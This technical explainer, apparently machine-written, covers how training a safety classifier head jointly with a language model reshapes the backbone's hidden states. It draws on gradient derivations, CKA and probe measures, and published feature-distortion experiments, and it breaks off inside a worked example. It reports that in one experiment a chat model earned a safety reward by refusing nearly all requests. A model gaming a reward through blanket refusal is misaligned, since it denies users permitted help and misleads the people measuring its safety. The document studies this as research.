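# How a jointly trained classifier head changes a generative model's internal representations

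## What is trained together, and what it means for the backbone to change

A classifier head is a small output layer that developers add to a language model so that it can label text as well as write it. A head that labels text as safe or unsafe is called a safety head. It adds little computation because it reuses what the model already computes while generating text, and it can flag a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. Some developers also use the head's errors to update the model's own weights, in the same training run that trains it to generate text. The same weights then serve both labeling and generation, and it is not obvious what happens to the features that generation relies on.

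Most language models are transformers, which work on tokens: words or pieces of words. A stack of layers, the backbone, turns each token into a hidden state, a vector (often thousands of numbers long) that every layer computes anew from the token and the text before it. The last layer's hidden state goes to the language-model head, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, write the probability of the next token as

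p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·u(y′))

Here x is the text so far, h(x) is its last hidden state, u(y) is the stored vector of token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. A token is more likely when its vector has a larger dot product with the hidden state.

The classifier head takes as input the same hidden state, or one from an earlier layer. The simplest head has a weight vector w and a bias b, and outputs p_unsafe = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Some heads are larger. The two-layer safety head in *SafeSpec* (2026) has about 33 million weights, which is still less than 0.05% of its 70-billion-parameter backbone. So if training can also change the backbone, nearly all the trainable weights that affect the safety score are in the backbone.

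### The joint loss

Joint training minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_LM + λ L_cls

L_LM is the generation loss, the average of −log p(y | x) over the tokens that come next in the training text. L_cls is the classifier loss, usually the binary cross-entropy −[t log p_unsafe + (1 − t) log(1 − p_unsafe)], where the label t is 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text. λ sets the weight of the classifier loss.

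Call the backbone's weights θ, the language-model head's weights U and the classifier head's weights φ. The gradients are then:

- for U: ∂L_LM/∂U
- for φ: λ ∂L_cls/∂φ
- for θ: ∂L_LM/∂θ + λ ∂L_cls/∂θ

Only the backbone receives gradients from both losses, except in models that reuse their input embeddings as the language-model head, where U does too. If the classifier head reads layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the classifier loss gives no gradient to layers 21 to 32, but those layers still have to work with layer 20's changed output.

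Published weightings of the classifier loss differ widely. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight of its safety heads' loss to 0.2 and switches it on only after 60% of training, because an earlier start could harm language modelling. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains a head that flags made-up names, dates and citations, together with LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to the backbone's weight matrices). By default, it puts 0.99 on the classifier loss and 0.01 on the language loss, a ratio of 99. The losses have different scales, so 0.2 and 99 are not strictly comparable values of λ. Still, "joint training" evidently covers both models trained mainly to write, with a small classifier loss added, and models trained mainly to detect, with a small language loss to limit changes in their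 writing.

### Four ways to attach the head

What matters for the backbone is which loss moves it.

- Frozen backbone: training changes the head and nothing else. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, fit a safety head to a chat model's last hidden states this way.
- Blocked gradient: the backbone keeps training on its generation loss, and the head trains alongside without affecting it. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this in a robot-control model, where the added module outputs movements instead of labels.
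- Joint training: both losses move the backbone, as in SafeKey.
- Classifier fine-tuning: the classifier loss moves the backbone and there is no generation loss. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, turn a small Qwen model into a guard that scores other models' answers token by token.

The stop-gradient operator blocks a gradient. *FineART* (2026), another robotics paper, defines it as the identity in the forward pass and a constant under differentiation. The head therefore receives the ordinary hidden state, but the gradient of its loss does not reach the backbone. The backbone's features can still change during training, but the head does not cause those changes.

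Classifier fine-tuning provides plenty of evidence that a classifier loss can reshape a backbone. But it is weak evidence about joint training, because a fine-tuned classifier, such as a guard model, is no longer trained to generate text, so its loss doesn't penalise damage to the features that generation depends on.

Whether a frozen backbone is good enough depends on what its hidden states already contain. Driess and colleagues got 0% task performance with a frozen backbone, which they attributed to the absence of robots from its pretraining data. By contrast, ShieldHead outscored dedicated guard models on average without changing the backbone, so a chat model's hidden states evidently contain a good deal of information about harm before any head is trained on them.

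### Detecting harm and lowering the harm score

Two quite different procedures both go under the description "training a model with a safety classifier".

The detection loss trains the model to make harm easier to detect. The label comes from the text, and the loss falls when harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low. The score-lowering loss always has "safe" as its target, so it falls whenever the harm score falls, for whatever reason. The two losses therefore push the score of a harmful passage in opposite directions.

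The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an example of score-lowering. It describes training a 4-billion-parameter chat model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a separate guard model judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With the chat model's thinking mode off, the share of responses that an independent judge model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The chat model had learned to earn the reward by refusing nearly everything, and the procedure did not require its hidden states to separate harmful from harmless requests any better. With a second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and 86.5% of responses were rated safe.

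The joint loss above is a detection loss. SafeKey also uses a detection loss, but Zhou and colleagues use it to try to change the model's behaviour. Their classifier heads predict whether the user's query is safe, using the hidden states just before the sentence that determines how the model will respond. They hope that a stronger safety signal at that point will make that sentence more cautious. They discard the heads after training, so any benefit has to come from changes to the backbone.

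### The comparison that isolates the head

To find out what the head's gradient does to the backbone, one would start from the same model and train it four times, on the same data and for the same number of steps:

- with both losses
- with the generation loss alone
- with the classifier loss alone
- with both losses, after shuffling the safe and unsafe labels among the examples

The effect of adding the head is the difference between a backbone trained with both losses and one trained with the generation loss alone. The classifier-only run shows how training the head would change the backbone without the constraint of the generation loss.

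The shuffled-label run controls for the disturbance that a new head causes in the backbone whatever its labels mean. The head starts with random weights, and gradients pass through them into the backbone from the first step. Driess and colleagues found that naive training with a randomly initialised action module harmed their model's ability to follow language commands, "presumably due to gradient interference". If true labels and shuffled labels change the backbone equally, the change has nothing to do with harm. The control probably overstates the generic disturbance, because a head with shuffled labels keeps making large errors, and so keeps sending large gradients, long after a head with true labels would have settled.

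Training with a head's gradient blocked from the backbone adds little for a safety head that developers later discard, because the backbone trains exactly as it would on the generation loss alone. It is more informative for a head that stays in use. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a model with an extra head for copying earlier tokens. That head lowered the next-token loss by 0.031 nats per token when its gradient reached the backbone and by 0.008 when the gradient was stopped, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the gradient reaching the backbone. The copying head has no labels or loss of its own, so this fraction can't be assumed to hold for safety heads, but the same comparison could be run on them.

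Many papers compare the finished model with the untuned one instead. This comparison cannot isolate the head's effect, because the untuned model also never trained on the new data. SafeKey (Zhou et al.) shows the size of the problem because it includes models trained on the generation loss alone. It started from three reasoning models and trained them on 1,000 harmful queries with careful answers plus 915 harmless queries. The table gives the percentage of test responses that GPT-4o rated maximally harmful, averaged over six test sets.

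| Model size | Untuned | Generation loss alone | Generation loss and safety heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.9 | 25.6 | 18.5 |
| 8B | 49.5 | 23.2 | 16.7 |
| 14B | 36.9 | 17.6 | 11.6 |

The 7B model with safety heads scores 33.4 points safer than the untuned model. Training with the generation loss alone accounts for 26.3 of those points, and adding the heads accounts for the other 7.1. The proportions are similar at the other two sizes. Side effects also need to be compared with the run without heads. On a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the 7B model's score for not refusing fell from 94.4 to 77.2 with the generation loss alone, a drop that would otherwise have been attributed to the heads.

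This is the closest published match to the case at issue, and it covers two of the four runs. It has no shuffled-label run, so part of the 7 points could in principle come from extra gradient of any kind. Zhou and colleagues did test for this with their other training objective, which hides the query and trains the model to produce the decisive sentence from its own restatement of the query. They compared that objective with ordinary language modelling on the same sentence with the same weight, and ordinary language modelling barely helped. They ran no equivalent check for the safety heads.

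Their evidence on hidden states is harder to interpret. They found that the heads' loss was consistently lower in joint training than when the heads' gradient was detached from the backbone. But in the detached version they also switched off the generation loss, which left the backbone frozen. The jointly trained backbone therefore received both the heads' gradient and further language training on safety data, and either could have made safe and unsafe queries easier to separate.

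### What counts as a change

Suppose training multiplies every final hidden state by some invertible matrix A, and multiplies every token vector in the language-model head by the inverse transpose of A. Then

(Ah)·(A⁻ᵀu) = h·u

and every next-token probability is exactly what it was. If A is a rotation, the features have rotated and the outputs have stayed the same. In raw numbers the backbone has changed completely, yet the model writes identically. Nielsen and colleagues also state the converse: provided the hidden states and token vectors span the whole space, two models with identical outputs on all inputs must be related by a matrix of this kind.

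If the language-model head stays fixed, as it often does with LoRA adapters, the final hidden states cannot change without changing the outputs, though hidden states in earlier layers still can.

Whether the backbone changed depends on the measure used, and the usual measures give different results. Their results for some idealised changes are given below. An old probe is a linear classifier fitted before the change, and a fresh probe is one fitted after it.

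| Change to the hidden states | KL divergence of outputs | CKA | Old probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation that later weights undo | 0 | 1 | can fail | as good as before |
| Uneven stretching that later weights undo | 0 | usually below 1 | can fail | about as good as before |
| All unsafe inputs shift along a direction that later layers ignore | 0 | can fall far | can fail | as good or better |
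| Low-variance directions vanish | depends on their use | can stay near 1 | can fail | can get worse |

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states for the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Put the first model's hidden states in a matrix X, one row per input, and the second model's in Y, and subtract the mean from each column. The dot products between all pairs of rows show which inputs lie close together in each model. CKA measures how well these two patterns agree:

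CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 for identical patterns, and rotation or uniform rescaling leaves it alone. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately kept it sensitive to uneven stretching, on the grounds that gradient descent is sensitive to it too. A small distortion does little harm to the score: *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks unlearn, has a proof that CKA then falls by a correspondingly small amount.

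For a safety head, CKA has an awkward weakness. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of hidden states, left a share ρ of them (at most half) in place and moved the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy tends to

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · (‖m‖² / s) · √D

where m is the mean of the points that stayed put, s is the average squared length of all the points, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions they effectively fill. In practice this is often small. One outlier among n inputs makes the first factor roughly 1/n. And the result still holds when the two groups are separable and the move preserves both the dividing plane and the margins. Pushing unsafe inputs away from safe ones along one direction is just what one would expect a safety head to do, so a sharp fall in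 CKA after joint training might reflect that single shift and nothing else.

CKA can also miss real damage. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting low-variance directions barely changed CKA, although probe accuracy dropped significantly. Still, when *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) evaluated similarity measures by how well they tracked differences in probe accuracy, CKA did better on language tasks than projection-weighted canonical correlation, one of its main rivals. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.9 between the jointly trained model and the generation-only model can't be interpreted without a reference value, and the natural one is the CKA between two generation-only runs with different random seeds.

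Linear probes test something narrower, namely whether a linear classifier can still read a given property from the hidden states. The probe must be newly trained on the changed model. *SceneMiner* (2026), a paper on driving-scene models, points out that freezing a head's weights does not freeze its inputs, so a head tuned to the old hidden states gets worse when earlier parts of the network change. An old probe's failure therefore shows that the hidden states have changed, while a new probe's failure shows the much more serious problem that the property is no longer linearly readable. Keeping the probe linear also helps. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a linear head chosen so that its accuracy would reflect the hidden states rather than the classifier's complexity. The head was refitted 100 times with different seeds to measure how much the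 fitting itself varied.

A newly trained probe for harm will almost certainly do well after joint training, since the training optimised for exactly that. Probes are informative when they test for properties the head had no labels for, such as topic or grammatical role. Even these show only that the information is present, not that the language-model head uses it.

KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's, averaged over some text. It is the right measure of whether the model writes differently, but a poor measure of whether its features changed. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map comes close to relating their hidden states. In their construction, the hidden states form clusters near the token vectors. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement,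 with the token vectors rearranged to match. As the token vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same tokens and the divergence goes to zero, but the two arrangements remain just as different. The result is only that such pairs exist. Two fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same weights and seem unlikely to drift into such different arrangements, though the theorem does not rule it out.

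How to interpret KL divergence from the original model also depends on the text it is measured on and the goal of training. Obeso and colleagues treat a low value as success, and they reduced it to 0.0046 with a KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues measured it on harmful answers and counted a higher value as success, because the model had moved further from its old harmful continuations. We can infer little about hidden states from either figure.

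Task scores are the least sensitive measure of change in the backbone. In the Qwen3Guard experiment, the scores of the model that refused 96.6% of the time barely changed, going from 19.1 to 19.5 on a mathematics competition test and from 41.7 to 42.0 on a graduate-level science test.

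## How the head's error moves the hidden states

The simplest classifier head, also called a logistic head, outputs p = σ(s) with the score s = w·h + b. The derivative of its cross-entropy loss with respect to s simplifies to p − t, where t is the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). The score changes with h at the rate w, so the chain rule gives

∂L_cls/∂h = (p − t) w

The size of this gradient depends on the head's error and the length of the head's weight vector w, and w also sets its direction. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so training pushes the hidden states of unsafe examples along w and those of safe examples the opposite way. An unsafe example that scores 0.5 is pushed 25 times as hard as one that scores 0.98.

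The language-model head sends its own gradient to the same hidden state:

∂L_LM/∂h = Σ p(y′ | x) u(y′) − u(y)

The language-modeling head's gradient with respect to a hidden state is the average token vector under the model's prediction, minus the vector of the token that actually came next, so it points in different directions for different text. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that part of this gradient is inevitably lost on the way to the backbone, because the head compresses one error per vocabulary token into a hidden state with far fewer dimensions. The classifier head's gradient is limited to far fewer directions. If the head is linear, every example pushes its hidden state along the same line.

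### A random head pushes before it has learned anything

Developers usually start a new head from small random weights. Every score is then near 0 and every p near 0.5, so every example has an error of about 0.5. The direction of w is also random, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to whatever direction separates harmful text from harmless text. For a given length of w, the first updates therefore push the hidden states about as hard as any later ones, but along a direction almost unrelated to harm. The loss still falls because the head can use any separation between the two groups, including one that training has just created.

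If w starts at zero instead, the backbone gets no gradient from the head at the first step. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the head's first update points w along the difference between the average unsafe and safe hidden states. The first push on the hidden states is therefore at least related to the labels, although the head's errors are still about 0.5.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Flow Regularization*, ran into this problem in joint training. They fine-tuned Qwen language models of up to 32 billion parameters on the usual next-token loss, while a second head learned to predict a vector summarising the meaning of the upcoming text. A randomly initialised head, they report, sends gradients large enough to destabilise the pretrained backbone. Their remedy had three parts:

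- They set the head's output layer to zero at the start.
- They blocked its gradient from the backbone for the first steps and then raised λ gradually from zero.
- They kept a moving average of the head's weights, so that the head would not run ahead of the backbone.

When they left out any one of these, either the backbone's loss oscillated violently or the head stopped influencing the backbone. A head loses its influence once it fits its targets by itself, because its error is then near zero, and so is the gradient it sends. Their head is not a classifier, and its targets carry far more information than a safe or unsafe label, so a safety head may well disturb the backbone less.

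### Kernel, direction and energy

The gradient at a hidden state does not settle where that hidden state will go. Training changes weights, and a weight change prompted by one example also moves the hidden states of others. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, derived the resulting movement. Their formula covers any number of classes. For a logistic head, one step of gradient descent on N examples with learning rate η moves the hidden state of an input x by

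Δh(x) ≈ (η/N) Σₙ K(x, xₙ) · w · (tₙ − pₙ)

- The kernel K(x, xₙ) is a matrix that measures how much a weight change that moves the hidden state of xₙ also moves that of x. It depends only on the backbone.
- The direction is w, as before.
- The energy, tₙ − pₙ, is the head's error on example n.

Ren and colleagues assume that the kernel changes slowly during fine-tuning. They checked this on a sample of inputs and found that it held for a pretrained backbone but not for a randomly initialised one. The assumption is less certain for language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approximation but cites results in which it does not always hold.

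With a fixed kernel, a linear head and errors that only shrink, the formula yields a bound:

average ‖h_T(x) − h₀(x)‖ ≤ c · (average |tₙ − pₙ| at the start)

The right-hand average is the "average initial energy". The constant c is the product of the learning rate, the number of steps T, and upper limits on the size of the kernel and of the head. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and it keeps growing with T even after the errors have vanished. In practice, it suggests that training the head alone first, with the backbone frozen, can limit feature change by lowering the initial energy.

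One experiment tested whether the head's error, meaning the gap between its predicted probabilities and the labels, matters separately from its accuracy. The researchers pretrained an image model on ImageNet, trained a new head with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tuned everything. In one version, they softened the labels while training the head by mixing in 10% of a uniform distribution, which kept the head from becoming fully confident. The head's training accuracy was 100% with and without softening. But the softened head had error left over when fine-tuning began on ordinary labels, and the average squared distance that the features moved rose from 6.7 to 9.3. Softening the labels in both stages, which removes the leftover error, reduced the distance to 7.4. This is good evidence that the error itself drives the movement.

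Besides distance, Ren and colleagues worked out how the features' length and direction change in a two-layer linear network with more weights than it needs. The table shows these changes as the head's initial prediction gets worse, from exactly right to zero.

| Initial prediction, as a share of the target | Distance from original features | Length of features | Direction of features |
|---|---|---|---|
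| From 1 down to ½ | grows | grows | changes slightly |
| From ½ down to α | grows | grows | changes sharply |
| From α down to 0 | grows | shrinks | usually keeps turning |

As the energy increases, the features always move farther, while their length first rises and then falls. A moderate error stretches features roughly along their existing directions, which can make classes easier to separate without rearranging the features much. A large error changes their directions. The threshold α lies between 0 and ½ and is close to 0 when the backbone's weights far outweigh the head's. This is usually the case for a safety head, so the range in which features shrink may be very narrow.

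### Swapping heads between backbones

Ren and colleagues swapped heads between networks to test whether a large change leaves the features incompatible with other heads. They pretrained a four-layer network on handwritten digits and then adapted it to 3,000 rotated and cropped images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They did this seven times, training the head alone for a different length of time before each fine-tuning run. They then combined every backbone with every head, without further training, which gave 49 models.

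The swapped pairs were less accurate than the original ones. Heads from other runs did not work on the backbones that had changed most, whose original heads had had little or no training of their own. The incompatibility almost disappeared among the backbones whose heads had trained for longer.

A swapped head is in effect a probe fitted to the old backbone, so its failure does not mean that the features lost information. The test is still relevant to joint training because the pretrained language-model head is also fitted to the old backbone. If the classifier's gradient moves the hidden states as drastically as a random head did in these runs, the language-model head will no longer fit them unless the generation loss adjusts one to fit the other.

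### Larger heads

A linear head may be unable to fit the training labels on frozen features, however long it trains, and the remaining error then changes the backbone during fine-tuning. A larger head can reduce that error. With a backbone pretrained on ImageNet without labels, replacing the linear head with a two-layer one raised the head's training accuracy on photographs from 92.7% to 99.1%. The features then moved slightly less during fine-tuning (a squared distance of 4.9 instead of 5.2), and final accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.5%.

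Moving the features less did not always improve accuracy. When a backbone pretrained on labelled images was adapted to simple line drawings, the two-layer head also fitted better and moved the features slightly less, but final accuracy fell from 69.5% to 66.7%. The drawings look little like photographs, so the features probably needed to change.

A large head that starts out random has the opposite problem. It takes longer to learn, so it sends gradients in inconsistent directions for longer. Ren and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a head much bigger than its backbone could overwrite everything the backbone had learned. Safety heads are tiny by comparison, but the extra capacity of a two-layer head still protects the backbone only if the head trains alone first.

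### Why some features move and others don't

Ren and colleagues were building on Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, who asked a narrower question: which inputs' features change? They analysed a network with a linear backbone, h = Bx, and a linear head v, trained on squared error. The gradient for the backbone is

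∂L/∂B = Σₙ 2(v·Bxₙ − yₙ) v xₙᵀ

where yₙ is the target for input xₙ. Every term ends in a training input. So if an input u is orthogonal to all of them, the gradient multiplied by u is zero, and its features Bu never change. Training changes features only within the span of the training inputs, meaning the inputs that one can build by adding and scaling them.

Changing the features of only the training inputs does harm because the head changes too. It adapts to the new features, so it makes errors on other inputs, whose features have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They proved that, when the pretrained features are good and the head starts out random or at zero, the error of fine-tuning outside the training span stays above some minimum throughout training, so early stopping cannot avoid it.

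A small example shows the mechanism. The correct output is the sum of two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, so the true weights are (1,1). The backbone computes one feature, h = B₁x₁ + B₂x₂, and pretraining has already set B to the correct weights, (1,1). The head multiplies h by v, which starts at 0.1. The only training input is (1,0), with target 1. Only v needs to change, from 0.1 to 1.

Fine-tuning changes the backbone as well. For half the squared error, and with infinitely small steps (gradient flow), the weights change at these rates:

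- dv/dt = (1 − vB₁) B₁
- dB₁/dt = (1 − vB₁) v
- dB₂/dt = 0

B₂ does not change because the second coordinate of the training input is 0. Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by B₁ gives the same quantity, so v² and B₁² grow equally fast. Their difference, v² − B₁², therefore keeps its starting value of 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Training ends when vB₁ = 1. Combining the two conditions gives v⁴ + 0.99v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.79 and B₁ ≈ 1.27.

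The model now gets the training input exactly right, since 0.79 × 1.27 is 1. But for the unseen input (0,1), it predicts vB₂ = 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early would make this prediction worse, because it rises with v, which climbs steadily from 0.1. Starting the head at zero would not help, because v would again end near 0.79. A zero start removes the arbitrary first update to the backbone, but the backbone still changes while the head is learning.

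Fitting the head first helps. With B frozen at (1,1), the head reaches v = 1. The error is then zero, so the backbone does not change, and the model correctly predicts 1 for (0,1).

### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. They compared fine-tuning the whole network from a random head with linear probing, which trains only the head, and with probing followed by fine-tuning. They tested each model on new images from the training source and on ten out-of-distribution sets. In one case, the training images showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

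| Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets and lost on the two whose makers had deliberately imitated the original data. The average gap was 7 points, but it shrinks to 5 without DomainNet, where linear probing scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. Early stopping did not close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

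Probing first also made the features change 10 to 100 times less across datasets. On the animal images, fine-tuning alone moved the features of in-distribution inputs by 0.0188 on average, while probing then fine-tuning moved them by 0.0011.

In the same measurements, fine-tuning moved the features of out-of-distribution animals by 0.0167, only about 11% less than those of in-distribution ones. The linear theory correctly predicts that they move less, but it also predicts that the features of inputs outside the training span do not move at all. In a deep network, a weight change evidently affects the features of nearly every input to some extent. A safety head trained on a narrow set of harmful prompts is therefore likely to move the hidden states of unrelated text too.

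The result also depends on how good the pretrained features are. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal test with a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning beat probing out-of-distribution, 71% to 66%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the reverse of their main finding. Across seven ways of adapting an image model and six training domains, linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. So a frozen backbone does not always transfer better. The evidence that a random head moves features more than a trained one is much more consistent than the evidence about which features are more useful.

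### When some change helps

Ren and colleagues replied to Kumar and colleagues that pretrained features are rarely ideal for a new task. If the head first trains alone until it fits perfectly, the backbone gets almost no gradient during fine-tuning and cannot improve. They recommend stopping the head's own training early, so that some error remains to update the backbone.

They compared three lengths of head training: none, 200 epochs (passes through the data), and a length chosen using validation data. The chosen length gave the best test accuracy in all ten combinations of pretraining and task. On a flower-recognition task, with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet without labels, accuracy was 77.0% with no head training, 84.9% after 200 epochs and 86.8% at the chosen length. But in seven of the ten cases, the chosen length beat the better of the other two by less than one point. It was also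 likely to at least match those two because it was selected from many lengths.

One result is hard to explain by energy alone. With a backbone pretrained on a small, low-resolution image set, 200 epochs of head training lowered flower accuracy from 60.7% to 44.0%. The head had reached only 7% training accuracy by then, so plenty of error remained to move the backbone. Presumably the trained head moved it in a poor direction because the features the head had to work with were poor.

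Ren and colleagues measured accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, where Kumar and colleagues also found that changing the backbone usually helps, so the two papers disagree less than it seems. If a safety head only has to detect harm, a chat model's features are already good, and there is little reason to let the head change them. If developers want the head to change the model's behaviour, as in SafeKey, a head that already fits perfectly when joint training starts will have almost no effect.

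### Tests on a language model

These experiments used image and graph models. Researchers have tested for feature distortion in reward models, which score a chat model's answers, but Tomihari and Sato (2024) ran the fullest test of the theory itself on a language model in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 13 text classification datasets.

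Probing first again reduced feature change. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, training with LoRA adapters moved the hidden states by 10.6 when it started from a random head and by 4.6 when it followed probing. This reduction, by a factor of about two, is much smaller than the factor of 10 to 100 that Kumar and colleagues found in image models with full fine-tuning.

Tomihari and Sato found that probing also helps by making the head's weights much larger. On the same dataset, the weights' overall size rose from 0.8 to 31 after probing, but was still 0.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. With a larger head, a smaller movement of the hidden states produces the same change in score, because moving a hidden state a distance d along w changes the score by d‖w‖. When Tomihari and Sato scaled the head up before fine-tuning, the hidden states almost always changed less, even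 though a larger head increases the constant c in the earlier bound. This shows how loose that bound is.

The large weights make the classifier overconfident. After probing and fine-tuning, the largest gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points. A standard correction, dividing the scores by a constant fitted on validation data, reduced this gap to 14 points. A safety head that blocks text above some probability would need this correction or a threshold chosen to suit its scores.

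LoRA has the same problem. In the linear model, Tomihari and Sato proved that, with high probability, the part of the kernel that comes from changes in the backbone is about the same for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, apart from a scale factor. LoRA can make the hidden states move less, but by this analysis it does not change which inputs move together.

### What a generation loss changes

In all of these experiments except that of Peng and colleagues, only the classifier loss trained the backbone. Joint training adds a generation loss, and whether a step that lowers one loss raises the other depends on the inner product of their gradients. The two-coordinate example shows how a generation loss can limit distortion and where it can fail to do so.

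A second head, g, stands in for the language-model head. Its target is also x₁ + x₂, and it starts at 1, so its output is correct for every input before training. The classifier head again starts at 0.1 and trains only on (1,0). The table gives the outputs at the end of training, and the correct value is 1 for every entry.

| Training | Classifier on (0,1) | Generation on (1,0) | Generation on (0,1) |
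|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier loss alone, g fixed | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Both losses on (1,0), g fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both losses on (1,0), g trained | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Both losses on (1,0), generation loss also on (0,1), g trained | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training with the classifier loss alone changes the feature, which makes generation worse on the training input. Adding the generation loss with g fixed returns the feature to its original value. If g can change too, a smaller overall change satisfies both losses. The feature B₁ settles at 1.19, and both heads settle at 0.84 to compensate. Generation is then perfect on the text in the training run but wrong on other text. The weight λ affects the path but not the end point, because v² + g² − B₁² stays constant for any λ. In a real run, neither loss reaches zero, so λ affects the end point too. Only generation training on the other input removes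 the error.

A generation loss therefore protects the features the model needs to predict the text it is trained on. SafeKey's generation loss covered fewer than 2,000 queries, most of them from the same harmful and harmless sets as its classifier data. It could therefore protect far fewer features than training on a broad sample of ordinary text would.

Even broad text leaves the head some freedom. Suppose that the language-model head is fixed and a last-layer hidden state sits where the expected language gradient is zero. Moving it by a small δ raises the expected language loss by about ½ δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The classifier's push and this resistance balance when

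Cδ = λ(t − p) w

The movement is largest where C is small, which is in directions that hardly affect the next token. The generation loss also resists movement only weakly where the model is almost certain of the next token, because C is then close to zero. So hidden states still move under a generation loss, but mostly in directions that the language-model head barely uses, where the movement would barely register in a KL divergence between outputs. The calculation assumes that each hidden state can move independently, which the shared weights of a real backbone don't allow.

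The closest experiment is older and used a different language loss, predicting masked words. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained classifier heads on RoBERTa-base with and without this loss, which RoBERTa was originally trained on. These correspond to the runs with both losses and with the classifier loss alone in the four-run comparison. The study did not include a run with the language loss alone.

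With the classifier loss alone, text from different sources became harder to tell apart in plots of the hidden states. A model trained to recognise paraphrased questions became almost 100% confident about Wikipedia passages, which were not part of the task. With both losses, the hidden states of out-of-distribution text stayed closer to the pretrained ones. The plots are two-dimensional and can distort distances, so the confidence scores are firmer evidence. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on out-of-distribution text, in percentage points.

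| Task | Classifier loss alone | With masked-word loss on task text | With masked-word loss on pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Paraphrase | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 8.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 |

Accuracy changed little, with the largest drop under one point. Pretraining text did better than task text on all three tasks, as expected if a language loss protects only what its text covers. But the runs on pretraining text also trained the model to match the original model's predictions, which could explain some of the difference. He and colleagues also penalized the length of the hidden states in their joint objective, so even the smaller gains may not come entirely from the language loss.

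## When the classifier loss and the language loss conflict

For a small enough step, one number determines whether training the classifier harms generation. Write g_LM for the gradient of the generation loss with respect to the backbone's weights, and g_cls for the gradient of the classifier loss. A step on the classifier loss alone changes the weights by −ηλ g_cls, where η is the learning rate. To first order, a loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with the change in the weights, so

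ΔL_LM ≈ −ηλ ⟨g_LM, g_cls⟩

If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, the classifier step raises the generation loss, which is called gradient conflict. Papers usually report the cosine of the angle between them, which has the same sign as the inner product and lies between −1 and 1.

In joint training, the generation loss takes its own step at the same time:

ΔL_LM ≈ −η‖g_LM‖² − ηλ ⟨g_LM, g_cls⟩

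Conflict tends to slow the fall in generation loss without reversing it. When the cosine between the two gradients is −0.1, the generation loss rises only if the weighted classifier gradient is more than ten times as long as the language gradient. This is plausible because a pretrained model's average language gradient on ordinary text is already close to zero.

### A worked example

A hidden state of (0.5, 1) and a classifier head with weights (2, 0) and no bias give a score of 1, so p = σ(1) = 0.73. If the text is labelled unsafe, the formula for a logistic head gives a gradient at the hidden state of (0.73 − 1) · (2, 0) = (−0.54, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, a step directly on the hidden state moves it to (0.554, 1).

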